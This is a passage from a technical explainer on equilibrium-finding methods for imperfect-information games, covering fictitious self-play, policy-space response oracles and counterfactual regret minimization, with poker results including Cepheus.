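average probability of an action = Σ (weight × reach probability × probability of the action) ÷ Σ (weight × reach probability)

The sums run over the past policies, and each policy's weight is its share of the rounds. The cards and the opponent's moves drop out because they affect all the policies alike. This average plays exactly like a player who picks one past policy at random before each game and uses it throughout, so Robinson's guarantee still applies.

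Heinrich and colleagues compared averaging with and without reach probabilities on Leduc poker, using five runs of 400,000 rounds each. Averaging without them gave noisy results, while every run that used them came much closer to equilibrium.

This algorithm is exact and visits every position in the game in every round. The paper's second algorithm, fictitious self-play, learns from sampled games instead, so it needs only a simulator of the game. Each agent uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response to its opponent's average policy, and it estimates its own average policy by counting the actions it took when playing its best responses.

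David Leslie and Edmund Collins proved in 2006 that fictitious play still converges with approximate best responses if their errors shrink to zero. Heinrich and colleagues suggested that a fixed amount of training per round might be enough, because each new policy changes the average less than the one before. The hundredth policy changes it by only 1%, so a response trained against the old average falls short of the best response to the new one by at most an extra 1% of the payoff range. They left open whether a fixed amount of training guarantees convergence.

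Sampling helped most in larger games. In six-card Leduc poker, the exact algorithm clearly beat fictitious self-play over 300 seconds of training, but in a 60-card version it learned more slowly. They also tested a game equivalent to the last betting round of limit hold'em, which has about 10 million positions but only around 4,000 information sets. When an expert supplied realistic probabilities for the players' hands, fictitious self-play reached an exploitability of 0.055 in 30 seconds. The exact algorithm was still above 0.13 after 300 seconds. (Both are half the published figures, which omit the averaging over seats.)

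### Neural fictitious self-play

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, replaced the tables with neural networks. Each agent trains two networks from two separate memories:

| | Best-response network | Average-policy network |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Estimated value of each action | Probability of each action |
| Training | DQN, a reinforcement-learning algorithm | Imitation of the agent's own best-response moves |
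| Memory | The most recent play | A random sample of all best-response moves so far |
| Memory size in Leduc poker | 200,000 entries | 2 million entries |

The second memory uses reservoir sampling. Once it is full, it accepts new entries with a steadily falling probability, each replacing a random old one, so every best-response move the agent has ever made is equally likely to be in the memory. Reach probabilities need no separate calculation, because the agent records whole games, and a policy that often reaches an information set leaves more entries there.

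To learn both networks at once, agents need best-response moves to imitate and opponents that play their average policies, so they cannot all play the same kind of policy all the time. Before each game, each agent therefore chooses its best response with probability η, called the anticipatory parameter, and its average policy otherwise. Heinrich and Silver set η to 0.1, so every agent trains against a mixture of 90% average policy and 10% current best response. This mixture approximates the opponents' average policy a short time ahead, because the best response is about to enter that average.

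In Leduc poker, exploitability fell to 0.06 per game, compared with about 2.4 for Timbers and colleagues' A2C agent. The exact algorithm typically takes about 1,000 rounds to reach 0.06. Larger networks did better, but the method was sensitive to its settings. Training diverged when the second memory held only recent moves, and progress stopped early when η was 0.5.

Heinrich and Silver also trained agents with DQN alone and fitted a network to their average behavior without using that network to play. Neither the final policy nor the average came close to equilibrium, even with the best settings they tried. They think this is because DQN agents always play their current best guess, so their experience is narrow and shifts abruptly, whereas an average policy changes more and more slowly and gives the networks steadier data.

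In limit hold'em they reported only matches, against the top three programs from the 2014 computer poker competition. Their agent lost to all three, by 52, 17 and 14 mbb/g, each with a margin of error of about 9. Expert humans typically win 40 to 60 mbb/g in high-stakes online games, so the two smaller losses are modest for an agent that started without any poker knowledge. However, that agent always took the most probable action under its average policy. The average policy itself lost about 50 mbb/g to one of the three programs, while the deterministic version lost about 20. Robinson's theorem applies only to averages, so it gives no reason to expect low exploitability from the deterministic version, even though that version did better in the match.

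Neural fictitious self-play is now mainly a baseline for newer methods, and it did not outperform well-tuned policy-gradient methods in the 2025 comparison by Rudolph and colleagues. Training against past opponents has lasted better. The Dota 2 agent OpenAI Five played earlier versions of itself in some of its training games, and the StarCraft II agent AlphaStar used prioritized fictitious self-play, which favors past opponents that are hard to beat. Picking one past policy at random for each game is equivalent to playing against the average of those policies. But OpenAI Five competed with its latest policy, and Robinson's theorem doesn't cover that policy.

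### What the average costs

To play the exact average, an agent must keep every past policy and draw one before each game, so storage grows with every round. A single network that imitates the average avoids that growth, but it adds imitation errors and needs a large memory, which held 30 million entries in limit hold'em.

Fictitious play also needs a new best response in every round. In a large game, finding one can take a full reinforcement-learning run, and the thousandth run changes the average by only 0.1%. Policies from the first few rounds, which responded to very weak opponents, count as much as the latest ones. In rock-paper-scissors with Wang's tie-breaking order, all three actions have appeared by round 5, and playing them equally often is the equilibrium. Fictitious play still takes about 4,400 rounds to reduce exploitability to 0.01, because it can adjust the proportions only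 by adding one action per round.

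## How do policy-space response oracles build a population, and what do they guarantee?

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) are a family of training methods that build a population one policy at a time. Each new policy is an approximate best response to a mixture of the policies already in the population. An oracle is any procedure that supplies a best response. PSRO extends the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003 for planning against an adversary who controls the cost function.

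Where fictitious play adjusts its mixture a little each round, double oracle calculates the proportions directly. Each player keeps a set of policies, and every round has three steps:

1. Find an equilibrium of the meta-game, the small game in which each player may choose only from its own set.
2. For each player, search the whole game for a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture.
3. Stop if neither response earns more than the player's current mixture. Otherwise, add both responses to the sets and start another round.

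Ficici and Pollack's Nash memory works much like double oracle, but it accepts any new policy that beats the current mixture, whereas double oracle searches for the one that beats it by the most.

### From double oracle to PSRO

In a large game, nobody can write down the meta-game's payoffs or calculate an exact best response. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced both with estimates:

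1. Start each player with one policy that moves at random.
2. Play many games between every pair of opposing policies and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Give the table to a meta-solver, a rule that turns it into a mixture of policies for each player.
4. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning. Before each training game, draw one opponent policy from the opponent's mixture and keep it fixed.
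5. Add the new policies to the population, simulate the missing pairings, and return to step 3.

The finished agent is the whole mixture, so it draws one policy before each game and plays it throughout. Because the opponents don't learn during step 4, each round is much like training an exploiter.

Lanctot and colleagues allowed any meta-solver, which makes several older methods special cases:

| The new policy trains against | Resulting method |
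|---|---|
| The opponent's latest finished policy | Iterated best response |
| All the opponent's past policies equally | Fictitious play |
| The opponent's equilibrium mixture in the meta-game | Double oracle |
| The opponent's policy that is still learning | Independent reinforcement learning |

### Rock-paper-scissors from Rock alone

Suppose both players start with Rock and use the equilibrium of the meta-game. As in the Nash memory example, the algorithm adds Paper, then Scissors, and then stops.

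| Population | Equilibrium of the meta-game | Its exploitability | Least exploitable mixture | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | 1 | Rock | 1 |
| Rock, Paper | Paper | 1 | 1/3 Rock, 2/3 Paper | 1/3 |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | 1/3 each | 0 | 1/3 each | 0 |

Adding Paper and then Scissors solves the game exactly, whereas fictitious play only gets gradually closer. But the equilibrium's exploitability does not fall after the first addition, because Paper alone is as exploitable as Rock alone. The reason to keep Rock becomes clear only when Scissors is added.

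The last column does show the progress. It gives population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the population's policies can achieve. For a population of Rock and Paper, the best mixture is 1/3 Rock and 2/3 Paper, which loses 1/3 of a point per game to either Paper or Scissors. Adding a policy never raises population exploitability, because every old mixture is still available. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that PSRO should reduce this quantity, since its purpose is to find a small set of policies that can stand in for the full game.

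Low population exploitability means only that some mixture of the population's policies is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a population of Rock and Paper has a population exploitability of 1/3, but an agent that plays the meta-game's equilibrium always plays Paper and loses every game to Scissors.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium if the players have finitely many deterministic policies and the best responses are exact. Each round adds at least one new policy unless both best responses are already in the players' sets, which must eventually happen because the number of policies is finite. At that point, neither best response earns more than that player's current mixture, because the mixtures are an equilibrium among those sets. No policy in the full game can earn more than a best response, so the mixtures are also an equilibrium of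 the full game.

PSRO inherits this guarantee only if its meta-solver finds equilibria and its estimates are good enough. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a milder condition on the best responses, which is that training must have some chance of finding a policy that beats the current mixture whenever one exists. In practice, when training finds no improvement, it may have reached an equilibrium or may just have failed to find a better policy. The survey cites a 2019 paper by Oliehoek and colleagues that calls this outcome a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium, meaning that training could not find a better policy with the available computation.

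The algorithm can also take a very long time to reach the guaranteed result. The number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of information sets, and in the worst case the algorithm has to add all of them. This happens in rock-paper-scissors, because its only equilibrium uses every action.

### An exponential lower bound

PSRO usually needs far fewer rounds than that. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, note that tens or hundreds of rounds have been enough for strong play in games too large to enumerate, but they prove that some games require far more.

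In the main example, each player picks a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The larger number wins one point, or two if it is larger by exactly one, and equal numbers draw. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose n − 1.

Suppose both players' sets contain the numbers 0 to 5. In the meta-game, 5 beats every other number, so both players choose it. The best response to 5 is 6, which wins two points, while any higher number wins only one. Each iteration therefore adds only the next number. If both players start from the same number, exploitability stays at 2 until they reach the top number, then drops to 0. Population exploitability also stays above 0 until then, because the top number wins at least one point against any mixture of smaller ones.

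Taking n rounds for n numbers is only linear, but Zhang and Sandholm make the number of rounds exponential in the size of the game by making the game's description much smaller than n. The players enter their numbers as k binary digits, one at a time, without seeing each other's digits. The game's state only has to include how the two numbers compare so far, so the game's size grows in proportion to k, while n is 2^k. With 20 digits, there are about a million numbers, and double oracle takes at least 350,000 rounds on average from random starting numbers. Tie-breaking can't reduce this, because the equilibrium of the meta-game and the best responses are unique in every round.

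This result doesn't carry over directly to poker, where positions form a tree and only one sequence of moves leads to each. In the number game, many sequences of digits lead to the same state. For zero-sum games on trees, Zhang and Sandholm prove an exponential bound only if the starting policies are the worst possible and every tie is broken in the worst way. The slow run also relies on adding responses that earn no more than the player already does, so it no longer works if the algorithm accepts a policy only when it improves the payoff by some minimum amount. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether such a rule would guarantee fast convergence on trees.

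### Other meta-solvers

A best response to an equilibrium of the meta-game can be badly overfitted. Scissors, for instance, is trained only against Paper in the second round, so it gets no practice against Rock. In a larger game, the new policy may never train in situations that the equilibrium policies avoid, and it may play badly there.

Lanctot and colleagues addressed this with projected replicator dynamics, a meta-solver that simulates the replicator equation on the payoff table but never lets a policy's probability fall below a set minimum. With four policies and an exploration rate of 0.4, the minimum is 0.4/4, or 10%. Of the rates they tried in Leduc poker, 0.4 brought the agents closest to equilibrium, while 0.1 worked best against fixed weak opponents.

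The PSRO agents that Lanctot and colleagues trained approached equilibrium faster than neural fictitious self-play, but then levelled off and ended up more exploitable. They attribute this to PSRO picking one complete policy before the game, while the average-policy network of neural fictitious self-play can learn accurate probabilities at decisions deep in the game. PSRO did score higher against fixed opponents.

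Later results don't show that a minimum probability is better in general. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared meta-solvers on Goofspiel, a game in which players bid for prizes with the cards in their hands. After 153.6 million steps of play with 13 cards, population exploitability (lower is better) was 0.37 with projected replicator dynamics, 0.23 with all policies weighted equally, and 0.19 with the equilibrium of the meta-game.

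They also proved that for any meta-solver that uses only the payoffs between policies already in the population, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N policies in which PSRO either never converges or has to add every policy. Such a meta-solver cannot distinguish between games that differ only in policies outside the population, so an adversary can design the rest of the game to make it fail. Some of these games have an equilibrium that uses only a few policies, which a solver with access to the full game would find in a few rounds.

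### Training several policies at once

PSRO trains its policies one after another, and each new policy may have to relearn the basics of the game. Lanctot and colleagues therefore also tested a parallel version, deep cognitive hierarchies, which fixes the number of levels in advance and trains them all at once, each against a mixture of the levels below.

They used it to study how much agents overfit to their training partners. In laser tag, two agents move around a small map and earn a point for each successful tag. The game isn't zero-sum, because being tagged costs no points. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs by independent reinforcement learning, then matched agents from different runs and measured how much of the pair's combined score disappeared:

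| Map | Independent learners | Ten-level hierarchy, full mixture | Ten-level hierarchy, top policy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small2 | 34% | 5.5% | 15% |
| Small3 | 63% | 8.2% | 27% |
| Small4 | 72% | 15% | 12% |

The independent learners differed only in their random seeds, yet they lost most of their score on the two larger maps when paired with an unfamiliar partner. The hierarchy cut the loss sharply, and playing the full mixture helped on two of the three maps.

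A hierarchy with a fixed number of levels has no convergence guarantee unless it has enough levels to hold every policy that the equilibrium needs. Its lower levels also keep changing while the higher ones train against them. *Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) fixed both problems by dividing the population into frozen and active policies. Each active policy trains against the equilibrium mixture of all the policies below it. When the lowest active policy stops improving, the algorithm freezes it and adds a new policy at the top. The lowest active policy faces only frozen opponents, as in ordinary PSRO, so the convergence guarantee still holds. The policies above it start training early, but their opponents are still changing, so doubling the number of workers less than doubles the speed.

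Rectified PSRO, another parallel method, lacks this guarantee. It trains each policy only against opponents that the policy already beats or ties with. McAleer and colleagues gave a counterexample that adds a fourth action to rock-paper-scissors, which earns 0.4 against each of the other three. Always playing the fourth action is the equilibrium. Starting from Rock, the population adds Paper and Scissors. Rock then trains against an equal mixture of Rock and Scissors, where another copy of Rock earns 0.5 and the fourth action only 0.4. Paper and Scissors also do best by copying themselves, so training stops with a mixture that loses 0.4 per game to the fourth action.

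McAleer and colleagues tested Pipeline PSRO on Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree of about 10⁵⁰ nodes, and it beat all existing bots. Those bots couldn't beat intermediate human players, so the wins show that the method scales to a large game but provide little evidence about exploitability.

### Mixing at every decision

*XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a small game that is hard for PSRO. Player 1 chooses one of two tables, both players see the choice, and they then play rock-paper-scissors at that table. Player 1 has six deterministic policies. Player 2 has nine, because each of its policies must specify a move for each table. With m tables, Player 2 would have 3^m.

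In 122 of 150 runs from random starting populations, PSRO added all nine of player 2's policies before it stopped. Player 2 needs only three to play an equilibrium, the ones that make the same move at both tables, each played with equal probability. But the best responses rarely produced those three without adding others first.

Extensive-form double oracle (XDO) lets a player combine moves from different policies. If one policy in the population plays Rock at the first table and another plays Paper at the second, the player may use both. At each information set, XDO's restricted game includes every action that some policy in the population would choose there. An algorithm such as fictitious play solves this game, and XDO then adds a best response from the full game to the population, as before.

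A best response can beat the equilibrium of the restricted game only by using an action missing from that game. Each round except the last therefore adds at least one action, and the number of rounds can't exceed the number of information sets, including those where the game ends. In Leduc poker, XDO needed about a tenth as many rounds as PSRO.

Each round can take far more computation, though, because the restricted game grows towards the size of the full one. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that solving the original game directly is faster when an equilibrium needs most of the actions. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) shows that XDO's error targets add to the computation. XDO halves its target each time it reaches it, and each new target takes about four times as many steps of the inner solver as the last. In the worst case, the total work grows exponentially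 with the number of information sets, even though the number of rounds does not. On sequential Blotto games, in which players repeatedly divide up limited resources, XDO was significantly more exploitable after visiting a million information sets than a variant that adds best responses at fixed intervals.

### Preventing exploitability from rising

In rock-paper-scissors, the first addition leaves the equilibrium's exploitability unchanged, but in other games an addition can raise it. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) gives an example with nine actions, where each action beats only the one just below it and the amount it wins roughly doubles with each step up. Every new action beats the current population but loses more to the next action, so double oracle's exploitability rises in every round until the last, when it falls to zero. This matters in large games because training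 usually has to stop long before convergence.

Anytime PSRO looks for the population mixture that is least exploitable in the full game. It trains an exploiter against the mixture while shifting weight away from the policies that the exploiter beats. The exploiter joins the population at the end of the round. Apart from approximation errors, exploitability can't rise from one round to the next, because the method minimizes it directly.

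With Rock and Paper in the population, it would settle on 1/3 Rock and 2/3 Paper. Paper and Scissors are both best responses to that mixture, so the next round completes the game only if it adds Scissors.

*Self-Play PSRO* (2022) adds a second policy to the population in each round. This is the time average of a policy that trains against the exploiter while the exploiter is also training. The average can be a mixed strategy, whereas a deterministic best response is a single pure strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, adding one policy that plays all three moves about equally could bring exploitability close to zero.

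### Choosing which policy to add

Anytime PSRO picks the best mixture of the existing policies but doesn't check whether the response to that mixture improves the population. Zhang, Yang and colleagues' Global PSRO adds this check. It selects several mixtures of the current population, one with an ordinary meta-solver and the rest at random, and trains a response to each. It then estimates how exploitable the population would be after adding each response. It adds the response with the lowest estimate, along with the exploiter it trained to make that estimate. A single network takes the mixture as input and produces all the responses, which avoids training each one from scratch.

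All the methods had the same total amount of play, including the games that Global PSRO spends on responses it throws away. The results on 13-card Goofspiel are averages over four runs:

| Method | Population exploitability after 19.2 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |
| PSRO with the meta-game's equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.193 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.191 |
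| NeuPL with AlphaRank | 0.244 | 0.132 |

NeuPL also stores its population in a single network, and AlphaRank weights policies by how often an evolutionary process would settle on them. The combination of the two was the strongest rival to Global PSRO at both points in the table, and it was ahead at the start. Global PSRO's lead at the end is large compared with the variation between runs, although these figures are estimates because an exact calculation would take too much computation for this game. Global PSRO also did better on Leduc poker, but not on Kuhn poker, where the meta-game soon resembles the full game.

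Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested the method with parts removed. Performance fell the most when they picked the new policy at random from the candidates or trained only the meta-solver's candidate, so most of the benefit comes from comparing candidates by their effect on the whole population.

### Making each round cheaper

Filling in the payoff table can take more games than training. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of four players with ten policies each. Adding the tenth policy for every player creates 10⁴ − 9⁴ = 3,439 new combinations, and simulating each one 1,000 times takes about 3.4 million games. Training one best response usually takes about 10,000 games. With two players, there would be only 19 new combinations, or 19,000 games, but that number grows with the population.

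Their method skips these simulations and estimates the payoffs from the games played during training. It also limits the population to a fixed window. A window of about 30 policies worked well in their tests. When the window is full, the method finds the equilibrium of the estimated payoff table, sets aside the policies that the equilibrium uses, and repeats this with the remaining policies until none are left. It then removes the policy with the least weight in the last group. This protects a policy that has a poor average result but beats a strong policy.

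Standard PSRO took 2.58 times as long as the windowed method in Leduc poker, 1.81 times as long in two-player Goofspiel and 6.23 times as long in three-player Goofspiel. The windowed method was also less exploitable than the baselines in both two-player games, though only slightly less than PSD-PSRO, a variant that rewards diversity, in Leduc poker. Liu and colleagues used different add-ons in the two games because they found that each helped in only one, so an untuned version might do less well.

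Removing policies also undermines the convergence proof, which assumes that the population keeps every policy. Like the Nash memory, a window can discard a policy that would be useful later. Without an accurate payoff table, it is also harder to choose the mixture that the finished agent should play.

*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) reduces the number of games needed for training. Standard PSRO trains each player's best response on a separate set of games. The paper's method plays one set of games, in which every player uses the current mixture, and trains all the best responses on the data from those games. Over 100 rounds of two-player Leduc poker with 10,000 games per best response, this halves the total number of games from 2 million to 1 million.

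The plain version worked in Kuhn poker but stopped improving in Leduc poker. The mixture's games contain little data on moves that the mixture rarely makes, and a good response may depend on those moves. The best fix was to have every player follow its unfinished best response half the time while collecting data. This nearly matched standard PSRO's result using half as many games. Replacing every tenth round with separate training closed the remaining gap.

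Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek prove that this kind of exploration preserves convergence up to an error of ε + 2Rδ, where ε is how far the best responses fall short of optimal, R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs, and δ is the share of exploratory moves. The bound is ε + R at δ = 0.5, the setting that worked best. No player can ever gain more than R by changing policy, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that setting, and only the experiments support using it.

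## How does counterfactual regret minimization work, and what did it achieve in poker?

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) plays against itself and, at every information set, moves its probabilities towards the actions that would have earned more in earlier rounds. It needs no best responses, which fictitious play and PSRO compute in every round. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of all its policies approaches an equilibrium. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm noted in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) that every competitive Texas hold'em program of the previous six years had computed its strategy with some form of CFR.

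### Regret matching

CFR is built on a learning rule called regret matching. Suppose a player chooses Rock and loses a point to Paper. Paper would have drawn and Scissors would have won a point, so the regrets for Rock, Paper and Scissors are 0, 1 and 2. The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to its total regret so far, which gives probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 in the next round. Actions with negative totals get zero probability, and if no total is positive, all actions are equally likely.

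Suppose the opponent now plays Rock. The new policy earns 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on average, while Rock would have earned 0, Paper 1 and Scissors −1. The regrets for this round are therefore 1/3, 4/3 and −2/3. Adding them to the old totals gives 1/3, 7/3 and 4/3, so the third policy is 1/12 Rock, 7/12 Paper and 4/12 Scissors.

The rule keeps regret low against any opponent, as the second round illustrates. Multiplying each old total by the new regret for the same action and adding the results gives 0 × 1/3 + 1 × 4/3 + 2 × (−2/3) = 0. This sum is zero in every round because the policy is proportional to the old totals. By Pythagoras's theorem, the sum of the squared positive totals therefore grows by at most the sum of the squared new regrets. In this round it grows from 5 to 22/3, an increase of 7/3, which equals 1/9 + 16/9 + 4/9.

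If payoffs span a range of Δ and there are A actions, that increase is at most Δ²A per round. After T rounds, no action's total regret can exceed Δ√(AT), so the average regret per round is at most Δ√A/√T. For rock-paper-scissors, this bound is about 0.035 after 10,000 rounds.

### Why low regret gives a near-equilibrium

Suppose player one has averaged 0.10 per game and the best single policy in hindsight would have averaged 0.13, so its regret is 0.03. Player two has averaged −0.10 and could have averaged −0.06, so its regret is 0.04.

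A fixed policy earns the same on average against the opponent's past policies as it does against the average of those policies. A best response to player two's average policy therefore earns 0.13, and a best response to player one's average policy earns −0.06. The exploitability of the two average policies is half the sum of these payoffs, or 0.035. This equals the mean of the two regrets, because the payoffs the players actually received, 0.10 and −0.10, cancel. If both regrets shrink to zero, so does the exploitability of the average policies.

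### Regret at a single decision

Poker has far too many complete plans for regret matching to track each one. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, put the number of deterministic policies in Leduc poker at more than 10⁸⁶. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, avoided this by running a separate copy of regret matching at each information set. Each copy learns from a quantity called counterfactual value:

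counterfactual value of an action = Σ (probability that chance and the opponent lead to a position × expected payoff after taking the action there)

The sum is over the positions in the information set. An action's counterfactual regret is its counterfactual value minus the value of the player's current policy at that information set.

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds the Queen, checks and faces a bet from an opponent who always bets with the King and bluffs with the Jack two times in three. Each deal has a probability of 1/6, so the weight is 3/18 for the King and 2/18 for the Jack. Folding loses one chip in either case, for a value of −5/18. Calling loses two chips to the King and wins two from the Jack, for a value of −6/18 + 4/18 = −2/18. If the player currently calls half the time, its policy is worth −3.5/18. The regret is therefore +1.5/18 for calling and −1.5/18 for folding,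 so the player will call more often.

The calculation leaves out the probability that the player checks with the Queen. A player who currently bets every Queen therefore still learns how to respond after checking, so it can correctly judge whether checking would be better.

Each round of CFR has four steps:

1. Go through the game tree with both players' current policies and compute the counterfactual value of every action.
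2. Add the new regrets to the totals at each information set.
3. Use regret matching on the totals to set the next policy.
4. Add the current policy to the average, weighted by reach probability as in fictitious play.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is never more than the sum of its positive counterfactual regrets. This is because the payoff difference between two policies splits into one term per information set. Each term is the counterfactual regret for the new policy's choice there, multiplied by the probability that the new policy makes the choices needed to reach that set. That probability is at most 1, so an information set can't contribute more than its largest positive regret.

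Adding up the regret-matching bounds gives an average regret of at most

Δ × I × √A / √T

where I is the player's number of information sets and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. In Kuhn poker, Δ is 4, I is 6 and A is 2, so the bound falls to 0.01 after about 11.5 million rounds. Real runs need far fewer. According to this formula, rounds should grow with the square of the number of information sets, but in the poker experiments of Zinkevich and colleagues they grew only in proportion to it.

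Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds in every game, a guarantee that fictitious play lacks. The guarantee requires perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or done. The algorithm stores only two numbers per action at each information set.

### Sampling and discounting

Most variants of CFR reduce the computation per round or the number of rounds. Monte Carlo CFR reduces the computation per round by visiting only a sample of the game tree. In the version that Brown and Sandholm describe, the algorithm simulates one hand, then goes back over one player's decisions and plays out what would have happened after each alternative action. The regrets are noisier, but each round takes a tiny fraction of the computation of a full pass. Researchers are still refining the sampling, as in *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*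 (2026).

CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014, resets any negative total regret to zero. If an action has a total regret of −50 and starts gaining +1 per round, plain CFR will not play it for another 50 rounds, while CFR+ plays it after one. CFR+ also gives later rounds more weight in the average. In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015), Tammelin, Burch and colleagues proved a regret bound for the new rule that helps explain its speed.

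Discounted variants of CFR reduce the influence of early rounds, when the policies are close to random. After 100 rounds of plain CFR, the first round accounts for 1% of the total weight. Linear CFR gives round t a weight of t, which cuts that share to 0.02%. Discounted CFR shrinks positive and negative cumulative regrets at different rates, and its usual settings halve the negative ones in every round.

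Predictive CFR+ treats the latest regrets as a forecast of the next ones and counts them again before choosing its policy. It therefore responds to the strategy the opponent seems to be moving toward, much as anticipatory fictitious play does.

### Variants found by a language model

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, automated the search for better update rules. They used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model (here Gemini 2.5 Pro) repeatedly rewrites a program and the best-scoring versions become the starting points for further changes. The search began with CFR+ and could change how the algorithm accumulates regrets, turns them into a policy and averages the policies. They scored each version by its exploitability after 1,000 rounds on four small games.

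The best program, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games in a comparison with seven versions of CFR designed by people. Li and colleagues then removed its parts one at a time. Three mattered on games outside the training set:

- **A late start to averaging.** The algorithm discards the first 500 policies. Without this, exploitability on the test games was typically about 100 times as high.
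- **Fast forgetting of negative regret.** The factor that multiplies negative totals starts at 1/2 and falls to about 1/3 by round 1,000.
- **Prediction.** The algorithm uses the latest regrets as a forecast, with a weight that declines over time.

Other parts seemed to overfit the training games. Removing the part that tracked how much regrets fluctuate made exploitability about seven times as high on the training games, but only about 7% higher on the test games. WOP-CFR, a simplified version with only the three main parts, was about 24% less exploitable than VAD-CFR on typical test games, though considerably worse on the training games.

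The late start may have worked partly because every run lasted 1,000 rounds, so a 500-round delay was always half the run. It isn't clear that 500 would suit a much longer run. Li and colleagues ran the search only once, tested games with fewer than 350,000 information sets, and gave no proof of convergence.

### Neural versions

Very large games have too many information sets for a table of regrets. Deep CFR (2019) trains a neural network to predict the regrets, so it can estimate them at information sets it has never visited. It learns from hands drawn by Monte Carlo sampling and, like neural fictitious self-play, trains a second network to imitate the average policy.

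Deep CFR has to try every action at a decision, which requires a simulator that can return to earlier positions. DREAM (2020) learns from ordinary playthroughs. To correct for the actions it didn't try, it divides each result by the probability of having sampled it. A result with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is therefore multiplied by 1,000, which makes the estimates very noisy. DREAM reduces this noise by subtracting a learned prediction of the result. ESCHER (2022) avoids the division. It learns the value of each position and samples the learning player's actions from a fixed policy, so the sampling probabilities no longer distort the comparison between actions.

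Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, point out that neural CFR methods mostly imitate the original CFR and have trouble incorporating its faster variants. Their method imitates the discounted and predictive variants. It converged faster than other neural methods that learn from playthroughs, and it played better in a large poker game.

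### Abstraction

Limit hold'em was too large for CFR in 2007, so Zinkevich and colleagues solved an abstraction, a smaller game that merges similar situations. In each of the four betting rounds, they sorted hands into ten groups by strength, which left 5.73 × 10⁷ information sets. Each CFR iteration sampled one sequence of groups per player and visited only 18,496 of the abstract game's 1.65 trillion positions. After two billion iterations, which took nearly 14 days on four processors, the strategy's exploitability within the abstract game was 2.2 mbb/g.

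In matches under the real rules, programs with finer abstractions beat those with coarser ones. For example, the ten-group program beat the five-group one by 20 mbb/g. But Zinkevich and colleagues could not measure exploitability in the real game, where an opponent can distinguish hands that the program treats as identical.

Abstractions can save more memory by letting players forget earlier cards, but this violates the perfect-recall condition. In *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012) proved a regret bound for one class of such abstractions, and the bound carries over to the full game. In three test games, a small increase in regret allowed a large reduction in memory.

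### Cepheus and limit hold'em

Cepheus, from the University of Alberta, solved limit hold'em without merging any strategically different hands. Bowling and colleagues first removed symmetries, such as those between suits, which left 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets. Storing the regrets and the strategy would still have taken 262 terabytes, so they rounded the numbers and compressed them to less than 11 terabytes. They divided the game into 110,565 parts and ran CFR+ on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. The 1,579 rounds took 68.5 days, or 900 core-years of computation.

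The final strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g, computed exactly. Bowling and colleagues call limit hold'em "essentially weakly solved" because a person could not detect a weakness that small in a lifetime. They imagine a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands in all. Even then, luck alone makes that opponent's average result uncertain by about 1 mbb/g.

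Cepheus plays the policies from the last round of training. Bowling and colleagues also computed the average policies across rounds, but discarded them because they were more exploitable. In practice, the last policies from CFR+ are often less exploitable than the average, although the usual convergence proofs cover only the average.

### Why a finer abstraction can be worse

Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, sped up the best-response calculation enough to measure earlier limit hold'em programs exactly. Bowling and colleagues list the results alongside each program's average loss to Cepheus, all in mbb/g:

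| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus, a strong opponent, than its predecessor did, but it was far more exploitable. Its designers had solved the abstraction in separate pieces, which allowed much more detail but removed any theoretical guarantee.

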